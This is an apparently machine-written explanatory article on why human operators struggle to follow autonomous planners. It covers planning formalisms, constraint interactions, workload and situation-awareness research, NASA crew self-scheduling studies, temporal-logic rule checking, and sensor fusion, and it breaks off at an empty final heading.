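# Why autonomous planners are hard for human operators to follow: constraints, sensors and information load

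## What planners take in and what operators must predict

An autonomous planner is software that chooses actions, and often their order and timing, to reach goals that people give it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists energy grids, self-driving cars, warehouses, air traffic control and search and rescue among the uses of such software. Most of these systems have an operator, a person who sets the planner's goals, reviews its plans or supervises their execution. Operators are responsible for what the machine does, so they must understand its plans well enough to stop a bad one. This can be difficult because a planner may take into account more facts and conditions at once than anyone can hold in mind, and it may change the plan while the operator is still reading the old one.

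In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reviewed routes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had planned for two drives by the Mars rover Perseverance. Each route was a chain of waypoints at which the rover takes up new instructions. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the engineers could not correct the rover on the way and had to make any changes before they sent the commands. They ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (readings that a spacecraft reports about itself), according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also looked at the route themselves and made minor changes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the drivers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor,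 where ground-level photographs gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. Claude had worked from overhead images and had not received those photographs.

### The planning problem

Researchers write planning problems in a fairly standard form. The version in Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, has five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, an initial state (the facts that are true at the start), a goal (the facts that must be true at the end), a set of actions, and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In symbols, an action *a* is possible in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state

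*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old state minus the facts that the action deletes, plus the facts that it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower total cost. Cost is the measure of plan quality here, and it can stand for time, energy, risk or some mixture of them.

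*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent is inside a locked house without the keys, and its goal is to be outside with them. Suppose the agent is a household robot and its owner is the operator.

Before planning starts, the owner sees the goal because she typed it in. She probably does not see the action descriptions, which an engineer wrote earlier. She also does not see most of the initial state. On a real robot, the initial state is a state estimate, the planner's current description of the world and the robot itself, computed from sensor readings and models.

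The planner then searches. Three true-or-false facts give only eight states, so the search ends at once. Real problems are much bigger. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations has 45 million possible versions of the action "load". The operator sees only the resulting list: get keys, unlock, exit. The list leaves out the sequences the planner rejected and the reasons for the order of the steps. Here she can work out those reasons, because unlocking needs the keys and leaving needs an unlocked door.

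During execution, the operator sees the robot move. If the plan starts with taking keys from a hook and the keys are not there, the plan fails at its first step. Textbook planning problems exclude such failures by assuming that the initial state is fully known, each action has one certain result, and only the robot's actions change the world. Planners for real machines have to relax these assumptions.

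If all goes well, the robot ends up outside with the keys, and the house is unlocked. Because the goal mentioned only the robot and the keys, the plan was valid, and it was also optimal if all actions are weighted equally. If the owner adds "the door is locked" to the goal, the planner will append a fourth step. She can instead state a constraint, a condition that a plan must satisfy, such as a time window, a required order or a battery limit. No plan can satisfy the constraint "the house is never empty and unlocked", although it sounds like the same wish, because the house is both for a moment after the robot leaves and before it locks the door. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios with a planner, explains that a precondition applies only in the state where its action occurs, whereas a constraint can rule out entire sequences of actions. An operator who reads a plan one step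 at a time can check its preconditions, but not every constraint.

Planners produce different kinds of output for review. A scheduler mainly assigns times and resources, such as instruments and power, to activities that have largely been chosen already. The software that orders Perseverance's daily activities is a scheduler. A motion planner finds a path for a body through space. The one that Sarwar built for a lizard-like walking robot works between a module that maps the surroundings while tracking the robot's position and a module that carries out the movement. Its output is a path that is easy to view on a map but comes with no reasons. A language-model agent writes its plan as text or code, as Claude did for the Mars drives, and there may be no list of preconditions behind the plan to inspect.

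### Predicting, understanding and checking

An operator who is given a plan must predict what the system will do, understand why, and check whether the plan is acceptable. A person can succeed at any one of these tasks and fail at another, though the three are easy to confuse. For example, pilots of the first airliners with automated flight control wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next, and a good cockpit would presumably show all of that at once.

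Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish prediction from understanding with the example of a robot crossing a grid towards a goal. The robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall, so it takes a detour. An onlooker who does not know about the arm expects it to go straight. Once the robot has set off on the detour, there is only one way left to finish it, so the onlooker can predict every remaining move but still has no idea why the robot went that way. In their book, they explain this using two models. The first is the robot's own, with its facts, actions, goal and costs, and the second is the onlooker's model of the robot. A plan that is optimal in the first can look foolish in the second, and watching more closely will not help much if the onlooker cannot see the missing fact.

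Checking is separate again. The owner of the household robot understands perfectly well why it left the door unlocked, and she still objects. Part of checking is mechanical: apply the actions one after another, confirm that each was possible, and test the constraints. A second program can do that. Confirming that no better plan exists is a much harder computation. Even deciding whether a problem has a plan of at most *k* steps is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method avoids an explosion of search time in the worst case. (Aiello and Georgievski add that worst cases may tell us little about typical ones.)

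Operators must also judge whether the goal and the constraints were the right ones, and they often cannot settle that in advance. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) treats planning as a process that begins before the goals and preferences are fully defined and continues until everyone involved is satisfied with a plan. On that view, the robot's owner did not make a mistake when she left the door out of her goal, because she found out that she cared about it by seeing a plan that ignored it.

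### Long plans and entangled plans

A plan can be hard to follow because it is long or because its parts depend on each other, and these two problems need different remedies. For example, a drone might have to photograph forty roofs with battery to spare. Checking the forty-step plan is tedious, but the operator can check one roof at a time and remove one without affecting the rest. If the battery only has enough charge for thirty roofs, the list of requests is just as long, but each photograph uses charge that another one needs. The operator then can't understand why the plan leaves out a particular roof without considering other roofs too.

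Fouilhé and colleagues use a domestic example with three goals: go shopping, cook dinner, and take the children to their sports match. Both cooking and the match are in the evening, when there is time for only one. If the planner returns a plan with the shopping and the match, nothing in the plan shows why dinner is missing. Someone who asks how to find time to cook needs to be told that the match would have to go. With three goals, most people would see this unaided, but plans do not show such dependencies, so an operator cannot tell from a plan's length how much thinking it will take to check.

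Length costs mostly time. Dependence calls for holding several parts of the plan in mind together, and people have a limited capacity for that.

### Mental workload and situation awareness

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has two concepts for what happens to an operator under these conditions. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload* and found none that everybody accepts, though many of them compare a task's demands with the mental resources a person has available. Workload therefore depends on both the person and the task, so the same plan can load a new operator heavily and an experienced one hardly at all. Researchers estimate workload from how well people perform, from bodily signals such as heart rate, or by asking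 them.

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA describes the score as a weighted average of ratings on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well people feel they performed, effort, and frustration. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) sets out a procedure in which people first give the ratings and then weight the scales by importance. Some researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average of six ratings from 0 to 100, as *Encouraging the Voluntary Mobilization of Mental Resources by Manipulating Task Design* does. The two methods can give different scores. If an operator at a desk rates physical demand at 10 and everything else at 70, the plain average is 60, but if she gives physical demand no weight, her score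 is 70. Scores from two studies are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Someone supervising a rover might notice that the battery is at 40 per cent, realise that this is too little for the afternoon's drive, and expect the planner to drop the drive. Low workload does not guarantee situation awareness, because a person who has stopped paying attention is also doing little work.

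Researchers can measure an operator's awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation at moments the participant cannot foresee and ask what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. Experts with full knowledge of the situation supply the correct answers. One flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, used 38 questions spread over six freezes. Participants had to turn to the right to write their answers, so that they could not look at the displays, and were scored by the number of correct answers.

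Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, collect the method's drawbacks from fourteen earlier reviews. Freezing suits simulators better than real operations. Researchers have to base the questions on a detailed analysis of each task, so they cannot simply reuse them elsewhere, and the reviews disagree about whether the interruptions disturb people. A rating form is much less trouble, but people do not know what they have missed, and Moens and colleagues report the argument that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Success or failure at the task can also affect the ratings. Some critics have long complained that situation awareness is merely a label for a collection of different mental processes. For plans, though, the third level clearly means that the operator can say what the system will do next.

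### What automation leaves to the person

A good planner may make the operator's work harder. The classic argument for this is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include handling abnormal situations, in which something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual.

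An operator who has to take over from an automated system is likely to have lost some of the skill and knowledge needed to run it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed moves, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used. People who control a process by hand keep a current mental picture of it, made up of predictions and partly formed decisions about what to do next. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but someone called in to take over in a hurry has to act without it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that former manual operators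 had brought with them and that later generations would not have. She counted scheduling among the skills that need practice, and people who no longer build schedules by hand may plausibly also lose their feel for which activities compete with each other.

Monitoring is also difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this because, as Bainbridge notes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which retells her argument, points out that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. Researchers now use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for this loss of skill and awareness in people who only monitor.

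Bainbridge's most relevant point for planners is that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more dimensions into account, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether to accept the computer's decision or the person's when they disagree.

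That claim is too strong for some of the systems described here. The JPL engineers had time to check their commands before sending them, and a simulation did the mechanical part of the checking. They also had photographs that the planner lacked, which gave them a good reason to prefer their own judgement at that spot. Her argument is stronger where a plan changes every few seconds, or where the operator has only the planner's display to go on. For operators who must follow the details, she recommended that the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the largest investment in training.

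## How constraints combine, and how many a person can track

Suppose a rover's camera is free from 10:00 to 11:00, and three tasks, A, B and C, each need it for 25 minutes. B must start by 10:10, because the shadow it has to photograph will soon be gone. The hour is planned by a greedy scheduler, which places tasks one at a time in priority order and never revises an earlier placement. This particular scheduler also starts each task as early as it can.

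If the operator ranks the tasks A, B, C, the scheduler puts A at 10:00. The camera is then busy until 10:25, which is too late for B, so the scheduler drops B and runs C from 10:25 to 10:50. If the operator ranks them B, A, C, the scheduler puts B at 10:00 and A at 10:25. Only ten minutes remain after that, so it drops C, even though C's duration, permitted times and last-place rank are the same in both cases.

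Three tasks have six possible rankings, with these results:

| Ranking | Tasks that run | Task that does not run |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | B |
| A, C, B | A, C | B |
| B, A, C | B, A | C |
| B, C, A | B, C | A |
| C, A, B | C, A | B |
| C, B, A | C, A | B |

The greedy scheduler runs B only when it places B first. An operator who ranks A above B and B above C presumably wants both A and B to run, which is possible with B at 10:00 and A at 10:25. The scheduler doesn't produce this plan because it places A first, in the only minutes when B could start.

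Any two of the tasks fit into the hour, as long as B goes first when it is one of them, but all three need 75 minutes. The three 25-minute requests, the one-hour window and the rule that the camera serves one task at a time form a conflict set, a group of constraints that no plan can satisfy together but that can be satisfied if the operator gives up any one of them. B's deadline is not in the set, because the tasks would need 75 minutes without it too. It does affect which task the scheduler drops, so "Why can't all three run?" and "Why didn't B run?" have different answers. Under the ranking A, B, C, the scheduler would have dropped B even if C had never been on the list. Under the ranking B, A, C, it drops C because of A and B together, and removing either of them would bring C back.

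An operator who reads the constraints one by one will find nothing wrong. Each task takes less than half of the hour, B's deadline is easy to meet, and no constraint mentions another task. Comparing the tasks in pairs does not reveal the problem either, because every pair fits. The operator has to add up the times of all three tasks to find it.

### How the possibilities multiply

In a longer list of constraints, a conflict could involve any group of them. Each of *n* constraints is either in a group or not, which gives 2ⁿ groups, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty one. Three constraints have 7 groups, ten have 1,023, and twenty have 1,048,575. The number of possible task orders soon grows even faster. Any of *n* tasks can come first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 can come second, and so on, so there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders. Three tasks have 6 orders, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty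 have about 2.4 billion billion.

These figures are worst cases. Checking a finished plan against twenty constraints takes only twenty checks, because a plan that satisfies all of them also satisfies every group of them. The million groups matter when no plan satisfies all twenty and someone has to find which combination of constraints conflicts. Even then, any group that contains a known conflict set must also fail, so it doesn't need testing, and some algorithms find conflict sets without trying every group.

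Constraints can also shrink a problem without making it easy to judge. *Enabling Astronaut Self-Scheduling using a Robust Advanced Modelling and Scheduling system* (Saint-Guillain, Vanderdonckt et al., 2023) gives an example with four tasks that must run one after another. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, but task 1 must come before tasks 2 and 3, and task 4 must come after both, which leaves only 1-2-3-4 and 1-3-2-4. Task 3 must also start at least an hour after task 1 ends and finish on the same day as task 1. On paper, 1-2-3-4 is clearly better, because task 2 fills the wait and all four tasks fit in one day, while the other order needs a second day.

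If task 1 runs longer than its planned hour, however, task 2 no longer fits into its time window and has to move to the next day. Task 3 comes after task 2, so it moves too, which breaks the same-day rule. The slower order still works unless task 1 takes more than four hours. A delay in task 1 makes task 3 fail because it moves task 2, even though none of the constraints on task 3 refer to task 2. There are only two plans to compare, but a person has to relate several facts to see which is safer.

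As with the drone that had to photograph forty roofs, the number of constraints matters less than how they interact. Suppose that twenty constraints fall into ten pairs, and that no pair affects another. Each pair has three groups that might conflict (either constraint alone, or both together), so there are 30 groups to consider. If any of the twenty constraints can interact with any other, there are over a million.

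There is some evidence from air-traffic control that people feel this difference. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, participants in a simulator reported higher workload when there was more traffic. Workload also rose with the complexity of the airspace, but not between the medium and high levels. The researchers suspect this was because the medium scenario put the same number of flights on fewer routes, making traffic denser in places. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a reason to test the idea but only weak evidence for it.

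### How many variables at once

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many related quantities a person can consider together by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a heater might protect a rover's battery at night but waste power during the day. In a three-way interaction, that dependence changes with a third variable, such as the season. The researchers chose these problems because they are hard to split into smaller ones that can be solved in turn.

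People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions, they did no better than guessing. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure with four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

The limit applies to variables that someone has to consider at the same time, not to the total number of constraints or activities in a plan. Most people would have no trouble checking forty separate time limits. The limit also applies to a task that is hard to do in steps, whereas people who build schedules work in steps all the time. Someone with the camera problem can notice that B is the hardest to place, choose its start time first, and then see what room is left, so she doesn't have to think about all three start times at once. The result suggests that an operator is likely to struggle when a plan requires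 her to relate about five variables at once and she has no good place to start.

### Novices building astronauts' timelines

Most experiments on actual schedules come from NASA. Professional planners on the ground spend weeks on the schedules of astronauts aboard the International Space Station. Crews on the way to Mars will have to do some of this work themselves, because signal delays will rule out quick answers from mission control. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have therefore studied how people who are not planners cope with a scheduling tool called Playbook. It shows each crew member's day as a row of blocks that users can drag into place, and outlines in red any block that breaks a constraint.

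An astronaut first rescheduled her own activities on the International Space Station in 2017, in a five-session test described in *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test* (Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues). *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning* (Zheng, Shelat and Marquez, 2023) reports that she could not resolve a complicated series of constraint violations within one day's plan. She said this was partly because she did not understand the reasons for the constraints, which Playbook did not give at the time.

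In *Crew Autonomy Scheduling*, Torr, Lee and Marquez report a ground-based pilot study that timed such work. Eleven people solved nine planning problems with 12, 24 or 36 activities, of which none, a third or two-thirds had a limit on when they could start or end. The mean time was 2 minutes 19 seconds for 12 unconstrained activities and 12 minutes for 36 activities with two-thirds constrained. That is about 12 seconds per activity in the easiest condition and 20 in the hardest, so the extra time did not come only from having more activities to schedule. However, everyone solved the problems in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the times.

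Marquez, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines*, then compared types of constraint. Their 15 participants, all novices, built timelines under four types:

- A time range limits when an activity can happen, for example between 9:00 and 10:30.
- A required resource has to be available, such as a communication link.
- Shared equipment, such as a treadmill, can serve only one activity at a time.
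- An ordering constraint puts one activity before another.

Each problem used a single type of constraint, applied to either a third or two-thirds of the activities, except for a baseline problem with no constraints. Both the number and the type of constraints affected how efficiently and how well people worked, and how high they rated their workload. Performance fell with many constraints, but the researchers thought novices might manage a low number about as well as none.

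Another 16 people received a full timeline and had to make room for new high-priority activities. In *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues ranked the conditions for both groups by a score that combined completion time, violations created, NASA-TLX workload and the quality of the finished plan. A higher score means a condition was harder relative to that group's average, so the two columns below rank the conditions separately and don't show absolute difficulty.

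| Constraint, and share of activities it applied to | Building a schedule | Rescheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Time range, two-thirds | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| Shared equipment, two-thirds | 0.26 | 1.13 |
| Ordering, two-thirds | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| Shared equipment, one-third | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Required resource, two-thirds | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Time range, one-third | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| Ordering, one-third | −0.34 | −0.75 |
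| No constraints | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Required resource, one-third | −0.68 | −0.57 |

For every type, more constraints made the problem harder, but in rescheduling, people found many ordering constraints easier than a few time ranges. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez and Karasinski, 2022) adds that time ranges took people much longer to resolve, while shared equipment led to more violations. Problems with a few resource requirements scored as easier than problems with no constraints. This may be because a constraint removes choices, or because participants seem to have done the unconstrained problem first, when they had the least practice.

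Most of the finished plans were good. Karasinski and colleagues scored them with the formula

*SQ* = 100 × *U*ₕ/*T*ₕ + 10 × *U*ₘ/*T*ₘ + *U*ₗ/*T*ₗ,

where *U* is the number of activities that the participant left out, *T* is the total number, and the letters h, m and l stand for high, medium and low priority. Lower is better, and the best possible score was 0.25, which meant leaving out two low-priority activities. In 226 of 248 trials the score was 0.75 or less, so the participants had placed everything of high or medium priority and left out at most six low-priority activities. In 194 trials they left out only three or four. Many constraints therefore cost people time and effort more than they spoiled the result. Playbook had a large part in this, because it marked every violation in red, and participants could keep moving blocks until the red was gone.

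In the same experiment, the researchers wrote an algorithm that filled the timelines by random choices, and they estimated the size of each problem by multiplying the number of options at every step. This size did not correlate with any of the human measures. The median was about 10 trillion in the easiest condition for people, which had few resource requirements, and about 40 million in the hardest, which had many time ranges. The reason may be that a huge number of options usually means many acceptable places for each activity. People do not search through all the options, and they run into difficulty when few acceptable places are left.

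No trial mixed different types of constraint, and Karasinski and colleagues say they do not know how combinations would behave. This gap is important because even the camera example, with just one piece of shared equipment and one time limit, combines constraints that the 31 participants never faced together.

Shyr, Edwards and colleagues (2021) report in *The Path to Crew Autonomy* that novices had less situation awareness when a constraint depended on more than one activity. Whether they were scheduling or rescheduling made no significant difference. This fits Halford's idea that the strain comes from relating things to each other, although it does not test his figure of four. It is also slightly at odds with the ranking above, where ordering constraints were fairly easy for people who rescheduled, even though these constraints always involve two activities. Those people may have produced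 good plans without being able to say much about them.

People also got better at the task quickly. In *Exploring Self-Scheduling Strategies and Heuristics in Novice Schedulers*, Karasinski, Shyr and colleagues (2023) used Playbook's logs to see in what order participants placed activities. Participants were told to go by priority, as a greedy scheduler does. Among people building a schedule, adherence to this instruction fell from about 75 to about 50 per cent during the experiment. At the start, about 30 per cent placed constrained activities before unconstrained ones of the same priority. By the end, 60 to 70 per cent did so for high- and medium-priority activities, although nobody had told them to. About a quarter ended up placing all constrained activities first, whatever their priority, which would have saved B in the camera example.

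Later studies took place in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a NASA habitat where crews live through simulated missions. In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025), 16 crew members each scheduled one day for their whole crew, half of them with scheduling aids. Those with aids were 20 per cent faster and created 33 per cent fewer violations, but with so few people neither difference was statistically significant. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary medians of 71 violations and 48 minutes without aids, and 58 violations and 44 minutes with them. Workload was 43 without aids and 45 with them, so the aids do not seem to have made the job feel easier.

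Crew members in that study discussed the schedule with each other despite instructions to work individually, which may have helped them. In *Evaluation of Self-Scheduling Exercises Completed by Analog Crewmembers*, crews in the same habitat finished the exercises faster as a team than individually, and rated them as less difficult.

### Judging a rule that many plans could satisfy

Operators do not always review a single plan. Sometimes they approve a rule, and the machine may then do anything that the rule permits. Engineers often write such rules in a formal language, partly because they believe that people will find them easy to interpret. One such language, signal temporal logic (STL), has an operator G for "at every moment in this period" and an operator F for "at some moment in this period". For example,

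G₍₀,₃₀₎(*distance to opponent* > 1) ∧ F₍₀,₃₀₎(*at goal*)

requires a robot to stay more than one square away from its opponent throughout the first thirty steps, and to reach the goal at some point within them. If the first half were missing, a robot could follow the rule and win, or follow it and run into the opponent.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people could tell safe rules from unsafe ones. They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal rules as interpretable, and found that none had checked this with human participants. They then recruited 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems). Each participant judged 30 cases of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. In each case, they decided whether the rule was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win),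 whether some plans that satisfied it would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33 per cent, but half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have beaten the average participant with about 50 per cent. People leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

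Unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers presented some rules as formulas, some in indented English, and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, but all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols, so longer rules could still be harder.

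The 13 people who knew formal methods well did somewhat better. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where 86 participants judged whether logical statements correctly described what a piece of code does.

An overlapping team then tried to help people by making them work through examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 adults a similar game in which the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". A control group just judged the rules. Two other groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the rule, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rule.

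| Group | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All groups scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The participants who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task for little or no benefit. With roughly fifteen people per group after exclusions, the study could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. Hurley and colleagues point out that accuracy below 70 per cent would still be unacceptable in most real operations. Scores were higher than in the 2023 study, but this does not show progress, because guessing is easier with two answers than with three.

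The drawings help to explain the errors. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the rule, so many participants had misunderstood it or were not trying. But understanding the rule was not enough. When a rule was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had found three good routes and took this as evidence that there were no bad ones. One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rule would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate them. They tested only a single session, and they note that students often need a term or more to benefit from this kind of learning.

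People seem to do better with simpler questions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic could write simple queries about the behaviour of a simulated car and understand the results. A query describes how a stretch of driving begins and ends, and can also constrain what happens in between. Some participants did not understand the constraints and most often ignored them. They could still get many questions right, but not those where the answer depended on the constraint.

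### How far these results apply to plan review

These findings do not show that people cannot follow constrained plans. The 15 participants in the NASA experiment were novices, not astronauts, and their finished plans were mostly good. Saint-Guillain and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the experiment demonstrated that astronauts are not good at solving such problems by hand.

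Participants in the NASA experiments were also building schedules, which is harder than checking them. An operator who receives a finished plan does not need to find a place for every activity, and software can confirm that the plan violates no constraints. The times from the experiments are probably too long for that kind of review. They are more relevant when the operator rejects part of the plan, because she is then building a schedule herself. If she insists on running B in the camera example, she has to work out which activities will move or be dropped as a result.

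The experiments with formal rules tested an unusually demanding kind of checking, because participants had to consider every route that a rule allowed. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data in which students and researchers decided whether one given sequence of events satisfied a rule, and found higher accuracy. The comparison is rough, because those people had training in logic and only two answers to choose from, but it makes sense that one plan is easier to judge than all possible plans. An operator who signs off a fixed plan therefore has an easier job than one who approves limits within which a planner may change its plan later. The second operator is in much the same position as the participants who judged rules, so their bias towards "valid" is a reason to worry.

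Relevant experience should help. According to Shyr and colleagues, professional planners on the ground have years of training and a detailed mental model of the constraints and the crew's skills and preferences, which lets them anticipate problems. None of these experiments tested such planners. The formal-methods experts in the 2023 study knew the language the rules were written in but had little practice checking them by hand, so their modest advantage is weak evidence of what a trained plan reviewer could do.

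Experts in many fields also group items into larger units, which psychologists call chunking. A human planner who thinks of "the morning exercise block" has one thing to remember instead of six activities and their equipment. Chunking is a way around Halford's limit, and designers can build such groups into the rules. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports that people read rules for a sorting robot faster and more accurately when the rules were arranged in a hierarchy than when they were written as one flat formula. The researchers recruited only 25 people, all with a scientific or technical background, and excluded those who did badly on the objective questions, so the result applies at best to people who already understand this kind of logic.

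Playbook does something similar with its "no-go zones", grey areas on the timeline where an activity would break at least one of its constraints. The user no longer has to combine the constraints in her head. But a grey area does not show which constraint is responsible, or whether mission control might be willing to relax it. Zheng and colleagues found that people could not plan successfully with such abstractions alone and wanted to understand the reasons behind them, so Playbook now also describes each constraint and violation in plain language.

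## How sensor readings and hidden state change a plan

In the camera example, the operator and the scheduler work from the same facts. A machine that moves through the world plans from its state estimate instead, and a tiny change in one sensor reading can change the plan.

### From readings to an action

Take a delivery drone that has dropped off one parcel and still carries another. A constraint lets it fly on to the second address only if its battery is at least 40 per cent full. Otherwise it has to take the parcel home. No sensor measures the remaining charge directly, so the drone makes two estimates, one from the battery's voltage and one from a counter that adds up the current used since take-off.

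The voltage drops for a moment whenever the motors work hard, so the software filters the reading to smooth out brief changes. A simple filter moves the old value a quarter of the way towards each new reading. If the old value is 44 and the new reading is 36, the filtered value is 44 + ¼ × (36 − 44) = 42.

The next step is sensor fusion, which combines the two figures into one. A common method weights each source by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error (the standard deviation), so that the more precise source counts for more. Suppose σ is 4 points for the filtered voltage and 2 points for the counter. The weights are then in the ratio 1/16 to 1/4, which gives

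*estimate* = 0.2 × *voltage* + 0.8 × *counter*.

Here are two flights on which only the counter differs, by a tenth of a point:

| | First flight | Second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage reading | 36 | 36 |
| Voltage after filtering | 42 | 42 |
| Current counter | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Fused estimate | 40.00 | 39.92 |
| Plan | Deliver the second parcel | Take it home |

If the errors of the two sources are independent, the fused estimate has a typical error of 1/√(1/16 + 1/4), or about 1.8 points. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the chance that the battery is at least 40 per cent full is 50 per cent on the first flight and 48 per cent on the second. Only one of the flights delivers its parcel, even though the two situations are practically the same.

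Classification, which labels a group of readings with a term such as "person" or "bush", can have an even sharper effect. A classifier usually scores each possible label, and the software adopts the one with the highest score. If a change in the light gives a different label the highest score, the planner receives a different fact, and different actions may become possible. The planner checks its preconditions and constraints against the state estimate, which consists of the labels and the fused numbers.

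Engineers can stop a machine from switching back and forth near a threshold by using two thresholds. The drone might turn for home below 40 per cent and resume its delivery only if the estimate recovers to 43. At 41 per cent it could then be flying in either direction, depending on which threshold the estimate crossed last. An operator who knows the rule and the current estimate still can't predict the drone's direction in that range without knowing the earlier estimates.

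### Three gaps between the operator and the machine

Suppose the drone's operator sees the raw data but not the estimate. On the first flight her gauge shows a voltage reading of 36 per cent, but the drone still flies on to the second address. It seems to have broken the 40 per cent rule, and the gauge doesn't show her the filter or the counter.

Displaying the estimate would fix that, but it could hide the uncertainty. Rounded to a whole number, the estimate is 40 per cent on both flights, so she would see the same figure and two different plans. She also could not tell a marginal decision from a safe one, which is why researchers have experimented with displays that include the uncertainty. Driverless cars raise the same problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice filed with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop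 on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that was potentially impassable. Someone who felt the car slow down could guess that it had detected the water, but not the likelihood the software had assigned to the lane being impassable.

The third gap occurs when a person sees the scene directly and forms a different picture of it from the machine's. Someone standing in the customer's garden can see a child whom a hedge hides from the drone's camera. The person has the better information here, as the JPL engineers did with their ground-level photographs. The machine can also have the better information, since a rover's planner may use thermal and power models of parts that nobody can look at. The gap is especially dangerous when a person assumes that the machine has detected everything she can see.

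### Data overload and alarm floods

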